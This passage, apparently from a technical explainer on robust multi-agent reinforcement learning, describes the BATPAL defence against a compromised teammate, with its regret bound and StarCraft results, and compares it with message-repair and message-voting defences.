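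The algorithm trains one attacker for each level. Each attacker learns to do as much damage as possible to the current team while keeping its severity against the ordinary team within its level. The team meanwhile learns to cope with all the attackers. Every agent also has a network that uses past observations to estimate which teammate, if any, is compromised and how severe the attack is. The agent's policy receives these probabilities as an extra input, so the agent can respond cautiously while the estimates are still uncertain.

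Sorting attacks this way can limit the team's regret, the additional reward it could have earned with the best policy against that attack. For a policy trained for level $k$ of $K$, the regret is at most

$$\frac{k}{K}\,(V_{max} - V_{min})$$

In the example, that is 20 points at level 1 and 80 at level 4. With only one level, it would be 80 for every attack. The proof assumes that the agents observe the full state and that their policy is the best possible for the level, so it does not guarantee how well a trained BATPAL team will perform.

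Kazari and Dán tested BATPAL in four games with teams of three to ten agents. The table shows how often a team of five won a StarCraft battle. Except for the defender in the last column, which trained against the attacker it faced, none of the methods had trained against any of the three attackers shown.

| Attacker's aim | Ordinary team | BATPAL | Best other robust method | Defender trained for this attack |
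|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Most damage | 0% | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| Damage while behaving fairly normally | 10% | 52% | 27% | 83% |
| Damage with more weight on normal behaviour | 38% | 71% | 74% | 90% |

BATPAL protected the team without reducing its performance when there was no attack. However, another method did slightly better against the attacker that behaved most normally. In the same battle, another method won 84 per cent of the time against BATPAL's own level 1 attacker, compared with 66 per cent for BATPAL.

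Without its estimates of which agents are compromised, BATPAL's win rate against the most damaging of these attackers fell from 72 to 33 per cent. A version given the attacker's true type instead of an estimate won only 34 per cent of the time. Kazari and Dán explain that the type describes only how severe an attack is, so agents that know it still cannot predict how an unfamiliar attacker will behave.

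Training takes a lot of computation because it requires an ordinary team first, then a robust team and an attacker for each level. Each attacker must also play against both teams, since the algorithm measures its severity on the ordinary one. The method assumes a single compromised agent that pursues the same aim for a whole episode, and training can still settle on a solution far from the best. The comparison tested every method against the same ten attack policies, so it measures how well they handle a variety of attacks. A new attacker that learns against the finished BATPAL team, as in the final test of the message filter, might do more damage.

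### Choosing and combining defences

The three multi-agent defences require different information and protect against different problems.

| | ℜ-MACRL | Message voting | BATPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects against | False messages from one or two agents in the tests | Up to $C$ false messages to each agent | One compromised agent |
| Examples of attacks for training | Yes | No | Yes |
| Extra work for each decision | Checking and repairing messages | Many policy evaluations | Estimating who is compromised |
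| Guarantee for the trained team | None | Yes, if the conditions hold | None |

A GAN could repair messages before a vote, but repairing them jointly would undermine the vote's guarantee. With seven agents, a single false message could alter all six repaired messages, leaving no clean ones for the vote. Repairing each message separately would avoid this, but the GAN could then no longer detect contradictions between messages.

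Instead, the GAN could repair each group of messages separately. If one of six messages is false and each group contains two messages, ten of the 15 groups remain unaffected and the guarantee still holds, provided the policy was trained on messages repaired in the same way. The GAN could also detect contradictions within a pair. None of these experiments tested this combination, and each agent would need 15 repairs per decision. Defense-GAN's search would have to evaluate the generator 30,000 times to make them, so a GAN that repairs data in a single pass would be more practical.
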